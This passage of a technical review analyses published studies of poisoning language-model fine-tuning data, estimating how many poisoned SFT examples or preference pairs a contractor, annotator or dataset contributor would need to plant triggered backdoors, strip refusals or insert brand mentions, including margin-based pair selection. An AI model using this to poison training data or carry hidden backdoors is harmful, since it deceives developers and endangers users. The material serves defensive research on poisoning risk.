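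Bowen and colleagues used datasets that were all the same size, so the number and share of poisoned examples varied together, and they cannot say which mattered. Their result is still indirectly relevant. If larger models need fewer poisoned examples and more clean data slightly weakens the poison, the two effects would roughly cancel, and the number needed would look constant as developers scale up both model size and clean data. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar.

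Other findings on model size are mixed. With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the errors the attacker intended as one with 770 million. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues found the same threshold at 1 billion and 8 billion. None of these models is close to the strongest current systems. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

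### Poison that lowers general quality

A theory from 2026 gives the share a larger role, but it concerns a different kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text after random corruption of their pretraining data. There is no trigger and no chosen behaviour. They found that the damage roughly follows a power law,

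damage ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the share of corrupted tokens, C is a constant, and the exponent a is generally not a whole number. Both C and a shifted with model size and with the length of training.

Fractional exponents are surprising because a smoothly behaved model at its optimum would normally give a = 2, as Halder and colleagues prove. They then construct a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme data points carry much of the useful signal, and the learner limits the influence of these points. A looser limit preserves more of the signal but lets in more of the poison. The best compromise depends on ε, which produces the fractional exponent.

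In this problem, damage scales with the corrupted share raised to an exponent that depends on how much data there is. The exponent is k / (k + 2) when the number of parameters stays in proportion to the amount of data, and 2 − 2 / k when data is abundant, where k describes how quickly extreme values become rare. With k = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. If the dataset grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000 items while the number of corrupted items stays at 100, the corrupted share falls a hundredfold. The damage then falls by a factor of about 22 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

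This is compatible with the findings of Souly and colleagues, because clean data counteracts general damage far more directly than it counteracts a backdoor. A low poison rate is therefore more reassuring for indiscriminate attacks than for backdoors. The constants from the regression problem should not be applied to a real post-training set, because nobody has measured them there.

### What each view predicts for a million items

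The difference between the views becomes large at the scale of a commercial dataset. The table uses an SFT set of a million examples, of which 40,000 are refusals, and the example pipeline's million preference pairs, of which 50,000 concern safety. For these datasets, it scales up the 90 poisoned examples from Sanderson and colleagues and the 5 percent poisoning rate at which Rando and Tramèr's attack survived PPO.

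| If success depends on | Poisoned SFT examples needed | Poisoned preference pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| the count | 90 | 2,130 |
| the slice rate | 800 | 2,500 |
| the share of the whole dataset | 3,700 | 50,000 |

For SFT backdoors, the bottom row is very probably wrong. Souly and colleagues added up to 99,000 harmless examples with little effect, and there is no obvious reason why the next 900,000 would behave differently. Their equation gives 35 poisoned examples for a dataset of a million, but it assumes the dataset has only 35 clean refusals. An attack on refusals probably needs between 90 and 800 poisoned examples. The German backdoor worked despite more than a thousand competing examples for each poisoned one, which suggests the lower part of that range. Poison as weak as the number lists would need more examples, and 500 in a million would most likely fail at a batch size of 128.

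The preference column is much less certain, because it extrapolates from one dataset and one attack. The count and the slice rate give similar figures there only because the pipeline's safety slice happens to be about as large as the dataset Rando and Tramèr used. If a developer collected 500,000 safety pairs instead of 50,000, the count would still be 2,130, but a 5 percent slice rate would require 25,000 poisoned pairs.

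## Which findings on supervised fine-tuning hold at small budgets?

The findings about attacks with narrow aims hold up best at small budgets. In published experiments, 10 to 100 poisoned SFT examples were enough to change how a model handled one phrase, one topic or one task. Those counts would be 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the example pipeline's SFT set. Much less is known about attacks meant to affect every request, such as inserting a brand name into any answer, because the main study of them used at least 520 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how many clean examples cover the same subject, and most of these studies did not vary that number.

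### One phrase, one topic or one label

Wan and colleagues tried to make a model read any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. They fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 on 5,000 classification examples and tested them on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. With 100 falsely labelled poisoned examples (2 percent of the data), a model with 3 billion parameters misread 92.8 percent of the negative texts that contained the phrase. When the poisoned examples had to be labelled correctly, the rate was 55.6 percent with 100 examples and 71.6 percent with 200. They tested as few as 20 poisoned examples, but report that correctly labelled poison needed at least 100. The model saw each training example ten times. After two passes through the data, the success rate with false labels was only 21.4 percent.

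Later in 2023, a study of open-ended answers found an effect with fewer examples. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned the 52,000-example dataset used to train Alpaca, an early chatbot built on Meta's first Llama model, so that the 7-billion-parameter version would write negatively about Joe Biden and normally about everything else. On 200 test prompts about Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0 to 26 percent with 26 poisoned examples (0.05 percent of the data) and to 40 percent with 52. It levelled off at about 45 percent, probably because some prompts asked for plain facts or for his achievements. Negative answers about Kamala Harris rose by only 1.5 points. The study didn't test fewer than 26 poisoned examples, so a smaller number might also work.

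Other attacks in the same study needed more poisoned examples. Getting the model to insert a fixed, irrelevant line into Python code began to work only at 260 examples, ten times as many. Yan and colleagues suggest that the line was hard to learn because it could go anywhere and was unrelated to the request. The effect also varied by topic. With 520 examples, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6 to 72 percent, but those about abortion rose only from 10 to 32 percent. The model had presumably read far more about abortion during pretraining.

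Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, poisoned 1 percent of each of four single-task classification datasets. The datasets had between 3,257 and 7,703 examples, so between 32 and 77 were poisoned in each. The attacker rewrote only the instruction in front of each poisoned text and left the text and its correct label unchanged. When the rewritten instruction appeared in a test prompt, Flan-T5 models gave the attacker's chosen label 88 to 99 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues did not test rates below 1 percent, so their results cannot show whether ten examples would be enough.

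Their comparisons do show how much the kind of example matters. With the same number of examples, the attack succeeded 95 percent of the time on average when the instruction was rewritten, but only 17 percent when rare words were put into the texts. The starting model also mattered. On three of the datasets, the attack succeeded 83 to 97 percent of the time on the base version of Llama 2 70B, but only 46 to 76 percent on the chat version, which had already been through preference training.

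### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

The best current evidence on very small numbers of poisoned examples comes from *PoisonForge*, which covers 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacker tries to make the model mention a year, an animal, a place or a person's name whenever a user asks for one kind of creative writing. In the main experiments, which used poems, 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones achieved an average success rate of 38.8 percent. Each of 11 models exceeded 70 percent in its most vulnerable setting, and the highest rate was 91.5 percent. On average, the unwanted content appeared in fewer than 0.5 percent of answers to other tasks.

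Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of content. When each poisoned poem mentioned the content five times and any item of the right kind counted, the rates were 77.9 percent for years, 59.4 percent for places, 51.4 percent for animals and 12.7 percent for names. The poisoned poems contained only seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, so they had learned a rule rather than just copying. With names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. Attacks aimed at one particular name succeeded much more often, at 50.4 percent.

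Poisoning also succeeded less often when the task gave the model less freedom. The success rate averaged 22.0 percent when the model expanded a summary into a story and 12.3 percent when it had to build a story around given facts. Longer outputs were also harder to poison. With a single mention of one fixed item, the success rate fell from 33.7 percent for 100-word poems to 11.4 percent for 1,000-word poems.

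With so few poisoned examples, the result depends on which ones are used. The benchmark repeated the experiment on three models with three different random samples of data. Averaged over the four kinds of content, the standard deviations stayed below 7 percentage points, but some individual results varied much more. For names in Gemma 2 9B, the success rate averaged 63.7 percent with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. An attacker gets only one sample, so the outcome is less predictable than the average alone would suggest.

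*PoisonForge* tested the effect of doubling the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20, using one model, Qwen 2 7B, on the hardest of its three tasks. The attack's success rate rose in seven of eight settings, and the average rose from about 7 to 14 percent. The largest gain was for one fixed name, from 4.8 to 28.6 percent. The one setting that got worse used a fixed place and fell from 19.6 to 9.0 percent. The test is too small to show how success grows with the number of poisoned examples, and *PoisonForge* has no results below 10. It also kept the clean set at 1,000 examples throughout, so it can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data.

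The training method made a bigger difference than doubling the poison. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Across three models, the average attack success rate was 43.1 percent with LoRA and 4.7 percent with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. The benchmark paper suggests that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence over more parameters. But the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain much of the gap, since the learning rate strongly affected the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. Yan and colleagues found the opposite pattern, as LoRA weakened their attack on Biden from 44.5 to 33.0 percent.

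The 38.8 percent average is therefore a reasonable guide for someone adapting an open model with LoRA on a small dataset, but a poor one for a developer who fine-tunes all the weights at a low learning rate.

### Clean examples on the same subject

*PoisonForge* gave the attacker another advantage. Its clean data contained no examples of the poisoned task, so everything the model learned about writing those poems during fine-tuning came from the attacker. The original Alpaca data was almost as favourable to the attack on Biden, since only 7 of its 52,000 instructions mentioned him.

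Yan and colleagues tested what happens without this advantage. They kept the poison at 260 examples and added ordinary answers to prompts about Biden. The slice rates here are calculated from their percentages and include the 7 original examples:

| Clean examples about Biden | Slice rate | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97% | 44.5% |
| 137 | 65% | 29.0% |
| 267 | 49% | 21.5% |
| 397 | 40% | 14.5% |
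| 527 | 33% | 13.0% |

The effect fell almost in proportion to the slice rate, although the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. The drop was steeper for the Python attack. With 260 poisoned examples, the model inserted the line into 29.3 percent of answers when there were no clean Python examples, and into 1.2 percent when there were about 520 clean ones.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the data, which seems to conflict with this result, but their attacks used a trigger to separate poisoned prompts from clean ones. A prompt about Biden has no such trigger, so the model probably learns a mixture of the poisoned and clean examples. The near-constant count therefore applies to backdoors, and an attacker who steers an ordinary topic has to compete with the clean data on that topic.

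This hardly matters for an obscure subject. If Biden came up as rarely in the example pipeline as in Alpaca's data, there would be about 13 clean examples about him, and 26 poisoned ones would still make up two thirds of the examples about him. In a set of a million examples, there would be about 135 clean ones, and the same 26 would make up 16 percent. It would be much harder to steer a model's responses on a popular subject, such as Python, with a few dozen examples.

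### Aims that cover more tasks

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of narrow and broad aims in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The attacker wanted the model to advertise an invented company.

| Where the poison was | Poisoned examples | Adverts on the poisoned tasks | Adverts on other tasks |
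|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 25 | 69.4% | 0% |
| A mixture of ten tasks | 50 | 69.2% | 5.6% |

Covering ten tasks took only twice as many examples as covering one. The 50 examples had little effect on tasks that the attacker had not poisoned, and Qwen2 14B advertised the company on only 1.6 percent of prompts from those tasks. However, when Chaudhari and colleagues trained a smaller model on the poisoned model's answers, the smaller model advertised the company on 33.4 percent of prompts from unseen tasks.

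Wan and colleagues found in 2023 that an attack using a trigger phrase to ruin a model's output on any task depends more on the variety of poisoned tasks than on the number of poisoned examples. They used 756 training tasks and measured how far scores fell on new tasks when the phrase appeared. A clean model lost 8.1 points. A model trained with 756 poisoned examples in two tasks lost 10.6 points, so the attack had almost no effect. When the same number of poisoned examples was spread over 36 tasks, the model lost 43 to 46 points.

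Five poisoned examples per task were enough to cause an average loss of 38.8 points. Wan and colleagues put the smallest effective total at about 100, though five examples in each of 36 tasks would make 180. The obstacle for an attacker is getting poisoned examples into that many tasks. The average contributor to *Super-NaturalInstructions* supplied 18 tasks, and poisoning that many caused losses that ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs.

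The broadest attacks have no trigger and aim to affect every request. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* introduced AutoPoison, which uses another language model to write the poisoned answers, and used it to train models to mention a brand or refuse harmless requests. The experiments used Meta's OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and two early Llama models. Both behaviours carried over to a test set of 15,011 human-written requests. Brand mentions became more frequent as the poison rate rose, and larger OPT models learned to make them more readily. Llama 2 was less affected than the older models at poison rates up to 5 percent.

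The smallest number of poisoned examples the study tested was 520, so it shows that a few hundred can change a model's general habits, but not whether 50 or 100 can. Yan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that scattered poison is inefficient. They compared 520 poisoned examples about their chosen topic with 520 that applied the AutoPoison method to randomly chosen instructions. The model trained on the scattered examples gave negative answers about Biden 10.5 percent of the time, compared with 44.5 percent for the model trained on the topic-specific ones, and it never inserted the line of Python. But this comparison measured a narrow aim, which scattered examples are poorly suited to.

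None of these studies tried to make a model stop refusing harmful requests on every topic without a trigger. Bowen and colleagues did, but their training data contained no competing refusals. In the example pipeline, 100 harmful answers would be mixed with the 4,000 or so refusals assumed earlier, a slice rate of 2.4 percent. Matching the 33 percent at which the Biden attack still had a modest effect would take about 2,000 poisoned examples, or roughly 2 percent of the whole set. This is only a rough guide, because refusals may behave differently from opinions about a politician, but it suggests that removing refusals on every topic takes far more poisoned examples than a backdoor does.

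### Who could supply the lowest successful counts

The table converts each study's lowest successful count into a share of the pipeline's 100,000 SFT examples. This assumes that the same count would be enough in a larger dataset, an assumption that is safest for attacks with a trigger. The attackers are the ones in the earlier budget estimates.

| Aim | Training set | Lowest count tested | Lowest successful count | Success at that count | Share of the pipeline | Who could supply it |
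|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert content in one task (*PoisonForge*) | 1,000 | 10 | 10 (1%) | 38.8% on average | 0.01% | contributor of one task |
| Negative answers on one topic (Yan and colleagues) | 52,000 | 26 | 26 (0.05%) | 26% | 0.026% | contributor of one task, or a contractor who writes answers |
| Force one label (Xu and colleagues) | 3,257 | 32 | 32 (1%) | 88.5% | 0.032% | contributor of one task |
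| Misread one phrase, false labels (Wan and colleagues) | about 5,000 | 20 | 100 or fewer (2%) | 92.8% | 0.1% | average contributor to a shared collection |
| Misread one phrase, correct labels (Wan and colleagues) | about 5,000 | 20 | 100 (2%) | 55.6% | 0.1% | average contributor, or possibly a user |
| Ruin any task when a phrase appears (Wan and colleagues) | 756 tasks | 5 per task | about 100 to 180 | scores fall 38.8 points | 0.1–0.18% | several contributors together, or a vendor |
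| Insert a line into Python code (Yan and colleagues) | 52,000 | 26 | 260 (0.5%) | 17.1% | 0.26% | average contributor, or a contractor who poisons most of their work |
| Mention a brand in any answer (*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*) | 52,000 | 520 | 520 (1%) | more mentions as the rate rises | 0.52% | a vendor, or a contributor who poisons nearly half of their examples |

The *PoisonForge* attack is particularly well suited to someone who contributes a single task to a shared collection. With about 62 examples and control of the whole task, that person would have more than the attack needs. The single-task attack by Chaudhari and colleagues assumed the same control and needed only 25 examples, or 0.025 percent of the pipeline. Both results should hold for this contributor if the developer's training settings are similar. However, the poison hardly spreads to other tasks, so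 real users would have to ask for something close to the contributed task for the attack to affect them.

The 100 to 318 SFT responses estimated earlier for one contractor would also be several times as many as are needed for the topic attack, if the contractor can choose the subject.

Ordinary users can't write the responses, so they can't carry out most of these attacks. The exception is poison with correct labels, which Wan and colleagues point out works even if the developer supplies the labels, so the attacker needs to control only the prompts. At OpenAI's old limit of 200 prompts per user, one account could have submitted enough for the 71.6 percent result. In practice far fewer would have reached training, because OpenAI trained InstructGPT on only a small fraction of the prompts users sent. The attack also depends on the developer training on short classification questions, which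 make up a smaller share of SFT data now than they did for the models Wan and colleagues copied.

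## Which findings on preference data and reinforcement learning hold at small budgets?

About 200 poisoned preference pairs are enough to corrupt a reward model. In the best-known experiment, changing the language model that PPO trained on the reward model's scores took ten times as many. DPO needed nearly as many poisoned pairs as PPO, unless the attacker could search the whole dataset for the most damaging ones. Most preference-data attacks that did not rely on a secret trigger used thousands of pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no preference pairs to poison, so an attacker's budget has to be counted in tasks.

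### From the reward model to the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr had their simulated annotator add a trigger to harmful prompts and reverse the labels in a safety-only set of about 42,500 pairs. They tested Llama 2 reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 2,200 pairs of responses, with and without the trigger, and recorded how often the safer response got the higher score:

| Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
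|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 212 (0.5%) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| about 425 (1%) | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| about 1,280 (3%) | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| about 1,700 (4%) | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| about 2,130 (5%) | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 4,253 (10%) | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary prompts would not notice the poisoning. With the trigger, 212 poisoned pairs lowered accuracy to 42.5 percent, which is worse than guessing but far from a consistent preference for the harmful response. At 5 percent poison, the model scored the harmful response higher in 72 percent of pairs with triggered prompts, about as often as the clean model had scored the safe one higher.

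The attacker gained little by choosing triggers or conversations carefully. Seven different triggers gave similar results, and poisoning only the most harmful conversations worked about as well as poisoning random ones. With 212 pairs, random selection did slightly better.

Rando and Tramèr then used the 7B reward models to train language models of both sizes with PPO. They collected answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model judge how harmful the answers were. The backdoor did not appear until the poison rate reached 5 percent, and it was stronger at 10 percent. When it worked, it extended to harmful requests on topics absent from the training data, and answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as safe as before.

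When all the poisoned prompts were about murder, 3 percent was enough, though the backdoor then had limited effect on other topics. That 3 percent may have been a large share of the conversations about murder. The reward model results for this attack stop at 5 percent, perhaps because there weren't enough such conversations to reach 10. If so, at the 3 percent rate the attacker had poisoned between 30 and 60 percent of them.

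### Is 5 percent impractical?

Rando and Tramèr call the poisoning rates needed for an attack to survive PPO "likely impractical". That is right if the attacker must poison 5 percent of all preference data, which would take 17 annotators in the example pipeline, but one safety annotator could poison 5 percent of the safety pairs. Because the dataset contained only safety pairs, the experiment could not show whether the attack depends on the poisoned share of all preference data or of the safety pairs alone.

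Even that annotator would have to falsify 71 percent of their work undetected to supply 2,130 poisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr call the absence of quality checks a crucial assumption. They say the same of reusing the annotators' prompts in PPO, which OpenAI did not do for InstructGPT.

Developers who reuse the prompts may still mix them with others. In the main PPO runs, every prompt came from the harmlessness data, so at 5 percent poison one prompt in 20 had the trigger. If PPO used all the prompts in the example pipeline, 2,130 triggered prompts would be one in 470. Rando and Tramèr tried adding helpfulness data, but only at 3 percent poison, where the general attack had already failed. That run therefore can't show whether a working backdoor would survive the dilution.

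It is fair to call poisoning "impractical" for a typical annotator on a large project, but the word understates the risk in a pipeline like Anthropic's in 2022, which had a few very busy annotators.

One person could easily corrupt only the reward model, since 212 pairs take four days at 60 a day. This matters most to developers who use a reward model directly, for instance to pick the best of several answers, because PPO's resistance doesn't protect them. The damage from that many pairs would still be modest, as the reward model gets more than 40 percent of the triggered pairs right.

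### Why PPO resists small amounts of poison

The attacker doesn't write the responses that PPO trains on. The language model generates them, and after SFT it usually declines harmful requests, so the harmful answer that a corrupted reward model would score highly seldom comes up. A simplified case with only two possible answers makes the effect clear. Let h be the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, and let r_H and r_S be the scores of the harmful and the safe answer. The training signal towards the harmful answer is then proportional to

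h × (1 − h) × (r_H − r_S).

If the model gives the harmful answer 1 percent of the time, the product of the first two factors is 0.0099. At 50 percent it is 0.25, about 25 times as large. The model therefore learns a backdoor slowly at first and faster once harmful answers become common, and a short training run may end before that happens.

The last factor depends on the reward model, because the false labels reach PPO only through it. The reward model has to score answers that the annotator never saw. After 212 poisoned pairs, it ranks answers wrongly only slightly more often than correctly, so many of the signals it gives PPO cancel out. Rando and Tramèr found that more poison also widens the gap between the scores when the reward model ranks answers wrongly. Throughout PPO training, the penalty for drifting from the SFT model counteracts the effect of the false labels.

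The number of triggered prompts also matters, because each one gives the model another chance to produce a harmful answer that scores well. At 0.5 percent poison, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, and training rewards safe answers on the other 199.

Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason for the resistance. Honest annotators often disagree, so this kind of training already has to tolerate wrong labels. That is plausible for sabotage without a trigger. It explains the backdoor result less well, because the labels enter through the reward model, and 212 pairs corrupted that model. The resistance seems to arise later, in PPO itself.

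The exact threshold is less certain than the general pattern. At 4 percent poison, the 7B reward model was reversed almost as thoroughly as at 5 percent, but only 5 percent produced a working backdoor. A different random sample of poisoned pairs, or a slightly longer run, could plausibly move the threshold by a percentage point. With a second pass through the PPO prompts, 3 percent poison also produced a working backdoor.

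PPO can make poisoning harder than SFT does, but it can also help a backdoor generalize. When Rando and Tramèr trained models on the same data with SFT alone, even 10 percent poison failed to produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts, whereas adding PPO did produce one. Souly and colleagues needed far fewer examples to make SFT models comply with harmful requests, but their attacker wrote the harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr's annotator was limited to responses from an earlier chatbot, some of which were probably only slightly worse than the alternative.

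### DPO and the choice of pairs

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of attack on the same harmlessness data, using DPO instead of PPO. They report that the attack succeeded with 0.5 percent of the pairs poisoned, and that PPO requires at least 4 percent.

There is a good reason to expect DPO to be more vulnerable. It trains directly on both responses in the pair, so the model doesn't have to come up with the harmful one. In the two-answer case, the signal towards the response labelled as better is

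β × σ(−m),

where β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and m is the margin by which the model has already learned to favour that response. At the start of training m is zero and the signal is β / 2, whether the harmful answer was common or almost unheard of. There is also no reward model in between to blur the false label.

The experiments show less of an advantage than this suggests. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared randomly chosen pairs with pairs selected for their effect. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts were, on a scale from 1 to 5:

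| Poisoned pairs | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| about 43 (0.1%) | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| about 212 (0.5%) | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| about 425 (1%) | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| about 1,700 (4%) | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| about 2,130 (5%) | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With random pairs, DPO needed 4 or 5 percent poison, about the same as PPO. Poisoning DPO with 0.5 percent worked only with selected pairs, 212 of which did about as much as 1,700 random ones. It also depended on long training. After two passes, the 212 selected pairs scored 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random ones. Mistral 7B was harder to poison at 0.5 percent. Measured with a clean reward model, the harm from 0.5 percent selected poison was 1.62 after five passes, compared with 4.57 for 1 percent.

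To select the pairs, the attacker trains a copy of the model with DPO on the clean dataset and calculates the margin m for every pair. They then add the trigger and reverse the labels on the pairs with the largest margins, where the clean model most strongly favours the safe response. Reversing the label changes the sign of m, which makes the signal as large as possible.

An annotator who sees one pair at a time cannot pick the most effective pairs to poison, because that takes the complete dataset and a good guess at the developer's base model. The best pairs were mostly different for each model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22 percent of their top 0.5 percent, and Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues still think closed models could be attacked through similar open ones, but the small overlap suggests that an attacker who guessed the wrong model would lose much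 of the benefit. The realistic attackers are the publisher of a dataset, or an intruder at a vendor who learns which model the customer is training.

Reversing labels without a trigger was far less effective. An attacker had to reverse 25 percent of the pairs, selected in the same way, to match the effect of reversing 50 percent at random. In the example pipeline, 25 percent of the safety pairs is 12,500, the full output of four safety annotators. Pathmanathan and colleagues call reversing 25 percent impractical, and in this pipeline that is true for the safety pairs alone as well as for the whole set. The result also supports the contractor who told Cox that choosing the worst answers had probably made little difference.

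### Angry phrases as triggers

Dutta and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the DPO data, without selecting pairs by margin, and found an effect. Their trigger was a family of angry phrases attached to violent requests, so a user could set it off without knowing about it. They generated several thousand phrases with GPT-4.1 for about $65 and used clustering to choose a varied set for the poisoned prompts. They tested the attack on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and OPT 1.3B.

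With about 425 poisoned pairs, Llama gave harmful answers to 56 percent of violent requests that came with an angry phrase it had not seen in training, and OPT to 42 percent. Small models often answer such requests badly anyway, so a better baseline is the same models poisoned by Dutta and colleagues with an unrelated fixed trigger. Those gave harmful answers to 34 percent (Llama) and 20 percent (OPT) of the same kind of request. Against that baseline, the angry phrases added 22 percentage points in both models. With ten times as much poison, they added 34 points in Llama and 46 in OPT.

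The annotator in the example pipeline could supply 425 pairs in about seven days. It is doubtful that the result would carry over to a large assistant. The poisoned Llama model also gave harmful answers to 20 percent of untargeted inputs, and the figure was about the same with the fixed trigger, which suggests that its safety training was already weak. The attacker had also poisoned the SFT data. The narrow target probably helped too, as it did when Rando and Tramèr restricted the poison to one topic.

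### What a log-linear curve predicts

Fu and colleagues compare the widest range of models, but they use more poisoned examples than most individuals could supply. In one attack, they rewrote the preferred response in 4,824 of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs (3 percent) so that the model would mention a company or political subject when a trigger appeared. Averaged over four subjects, the success rate ranged from 0.7 percent for Yi 1.5 9B to 81.9 percent for Qwen 1.5 14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

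In the other attack, they added a trigger to 3,098 pairs from UltraFeedback, 5 percent of the set, and reversed the labels. They chose pairs whose responses were similar in overall quality but differed in one respect, such as helpfulness. When the trigger appeared, Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score fell from 64 to 16, while an attack on honesty lowered the honesty score only from 71 to 64. Replacing DPO with any of four related methods made at most a modest difference. In a test on Llama 2 7B, the average damage was between 23 and 30 points for all five methods.

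The wording of the trigger could matter more than any of this. At the same poison rate, Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla in about 6 percent of triggered answers with the standard trigger and in 97 percent with another. The training stage also mattered. When Fu and colleagues put this kind of poison into the SFT data instead, average success rose from 43 to 95 percent on Llama 3 8B and from 4 to 86 percent on Phi-2. An attacker who can write responses would therefore do better to poison the SFT data.

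For three of the 22 models and two of the subjects, Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01 to 5 percent and fitted the equation

log f = a × r + b,

where f is the share of triggered answers that mention the subject, r is the poison rate as a fraction, and a and b are constants. They call this relationship log-linear and conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. The equation itself implies something different. Each added percentage point of poison multiplies f by the same factor, so the effect is explosive at high rates and almost nothing at low ones. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41, which gives:

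| Poison rate | Poisoned pairs | Predicted mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.01% | 16 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 161 | 0.07% |
| 0.5% | 804 | 0.12% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 4.5% |
| 5% | 8,040 | 79% |

Across all six fitted curves, 0.5 percent poison multiplies mentions by 1.3 to 2.5. For an attacker with 250 pairs in the example pipeline, the Tesla curve predicts almost no effect, whether the effect depends on the poison's share of the million pairs or on the number of poisoned pairs. With 3,000 pairs, the curve predicts mentions in 0.09 percent of answers if the share matters and 0.9 percent if the number does.

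Below 0.01 percent poison, or 16 pairs, the curve predicts that the model behaves like a clean one. This is extrapolation, and the data just above that rate don't support it either. The clean model mentioned Tesla in 5 of 8,552 test answers, and at 0.01 percent poison the curve predicts an increase of less than a tenth of one answer, which no test of that size could detect. The curve fits well because of the higher rates, where the effect is large. A curve with a sharp threshold at a few dozen pairs would differ from this one only at rates where the test can barely detect an effect.

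The equations are also unreliable inside the tested range. For Llama 3 8B and Trump, they predict that 189 percent of answers will mention him at 3 percent poison, which is impossible. For Qwen 1.5 14B and Tesla, they predict 6.5 percent of answers at the same poison rate, but the main experiment found about 65 percent. The choice of trigger can also raise success from 6 to 97 percent, so a curve for one trigger is weak evidence of the minimum amount of poison a better trigger would need.

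### Longer answers and favourable mentions

PPO gives less protection against attacks that change something the model already does. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an annotator who can only reverse labels, which is closer to most annotation jobs than writing triggered prompts. The attack aimed to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model write longer answers, which cost more to produce. They reversed about 16,500 labels, 5 percent of a safety dataset with about 330,000 pairs, then trained a reward model and ran PPO.

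RankPoison selects which labels to reverse in three steps. It starts with pairs in which the preferred response is the shorter one. It then keeps those that a clean reward model scores almost equally, so that reversing them does little harm to safety. Of these, it takes the pairs with the largest difference in length. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, compared with 74 when the attacker picked at random from the pairs left after the first step. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 percent with RankPoison and to 13.7 percent with random picks, so the selection also made the attack harder to notice.

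An ordinary question word could serve as the trigger, so an annotator would not have to insert anything into the prompts. Wang and colleagues reversed labels only on questions that began with one such word. The resulting model gave longer answers than the clean model to 70 percent of questions beginning with that word and 54 percent of others.

This fits the explanation of why PPO resisted the jailbreak backdoor. Answers vary in length from the start, so the model produces plenty of long ones for the reward model to favour. The budget is less realistic, because five or six safety annotators would have to reverse every label they gave for 50 days. They still couldn't choose which pairs to reverse, since that takes the full dataset and a clean reward model. Wang and colleagues report their main results only at 5 percent, so these don't show how many fewer labels would have been enough.

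Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make the model mention a chosen company or group favourably, or unfavourably, in any answer. They also wrote the poisoned responses and added them to the SFT data. They counted an attack as successful if at least 10 percent of the answers contained the desired mention, and 18 of 24 attacks met that threshold after three rounds of best-of-N training. On the helpfulness data, with 2,000 poisoned pairs, all six attacks aimed at favourable mentions produced them in nearly every answer. Mentions of one company rose from 12 percent of answers after SFT to 73 percent after the first round and almost 100 percent after the second. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and five of those twelve attacks failed.

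The success rate was somewhat higher in the helpfulness data than in SHP (10 of 12 attacks compared with 8). Baumgärtner and colleagues tested smaller amounts on the reward model alone. They measured how often it scored the poisoned response above the one people had originally preferred:

| Dataset | Poisoned pairs | Poisoned response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data | 2,000 (4.6%) | 87.8% |
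| Helpfulness data | 1,000 (2.3%) | 86.2% |
| SHP | 3,500 (1%) | 89.8% |
| SHP | 2,000 (0.6%) | 78.7% |

In the full experiments, the attack rarely reached the language model unless the figure was at least about 83 percent. By that standard, 1,000 pairs would often be enough in the helpfulness data, but 2,000 would often be too few in SHP. With 1,000 pairs, however, the reward model mostly failed to distinguish favourable from unfavourable mentions, which would defeat an advertiser's purpose.

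Baumgärtner and colleagues also suggest that an attacker who can poison only the reward model needs a language model that already mentions the subject in more than 5.3 percent of its answers. This threshold looks too strict given their own results. In one successful attack, the desired mention appeared in only 0.8 percent of answers after SFT, and in another it rose from 1.9 to 56 percent. With 32 attempts at each prompt, best-of-N training can find and amplify a rare answer.

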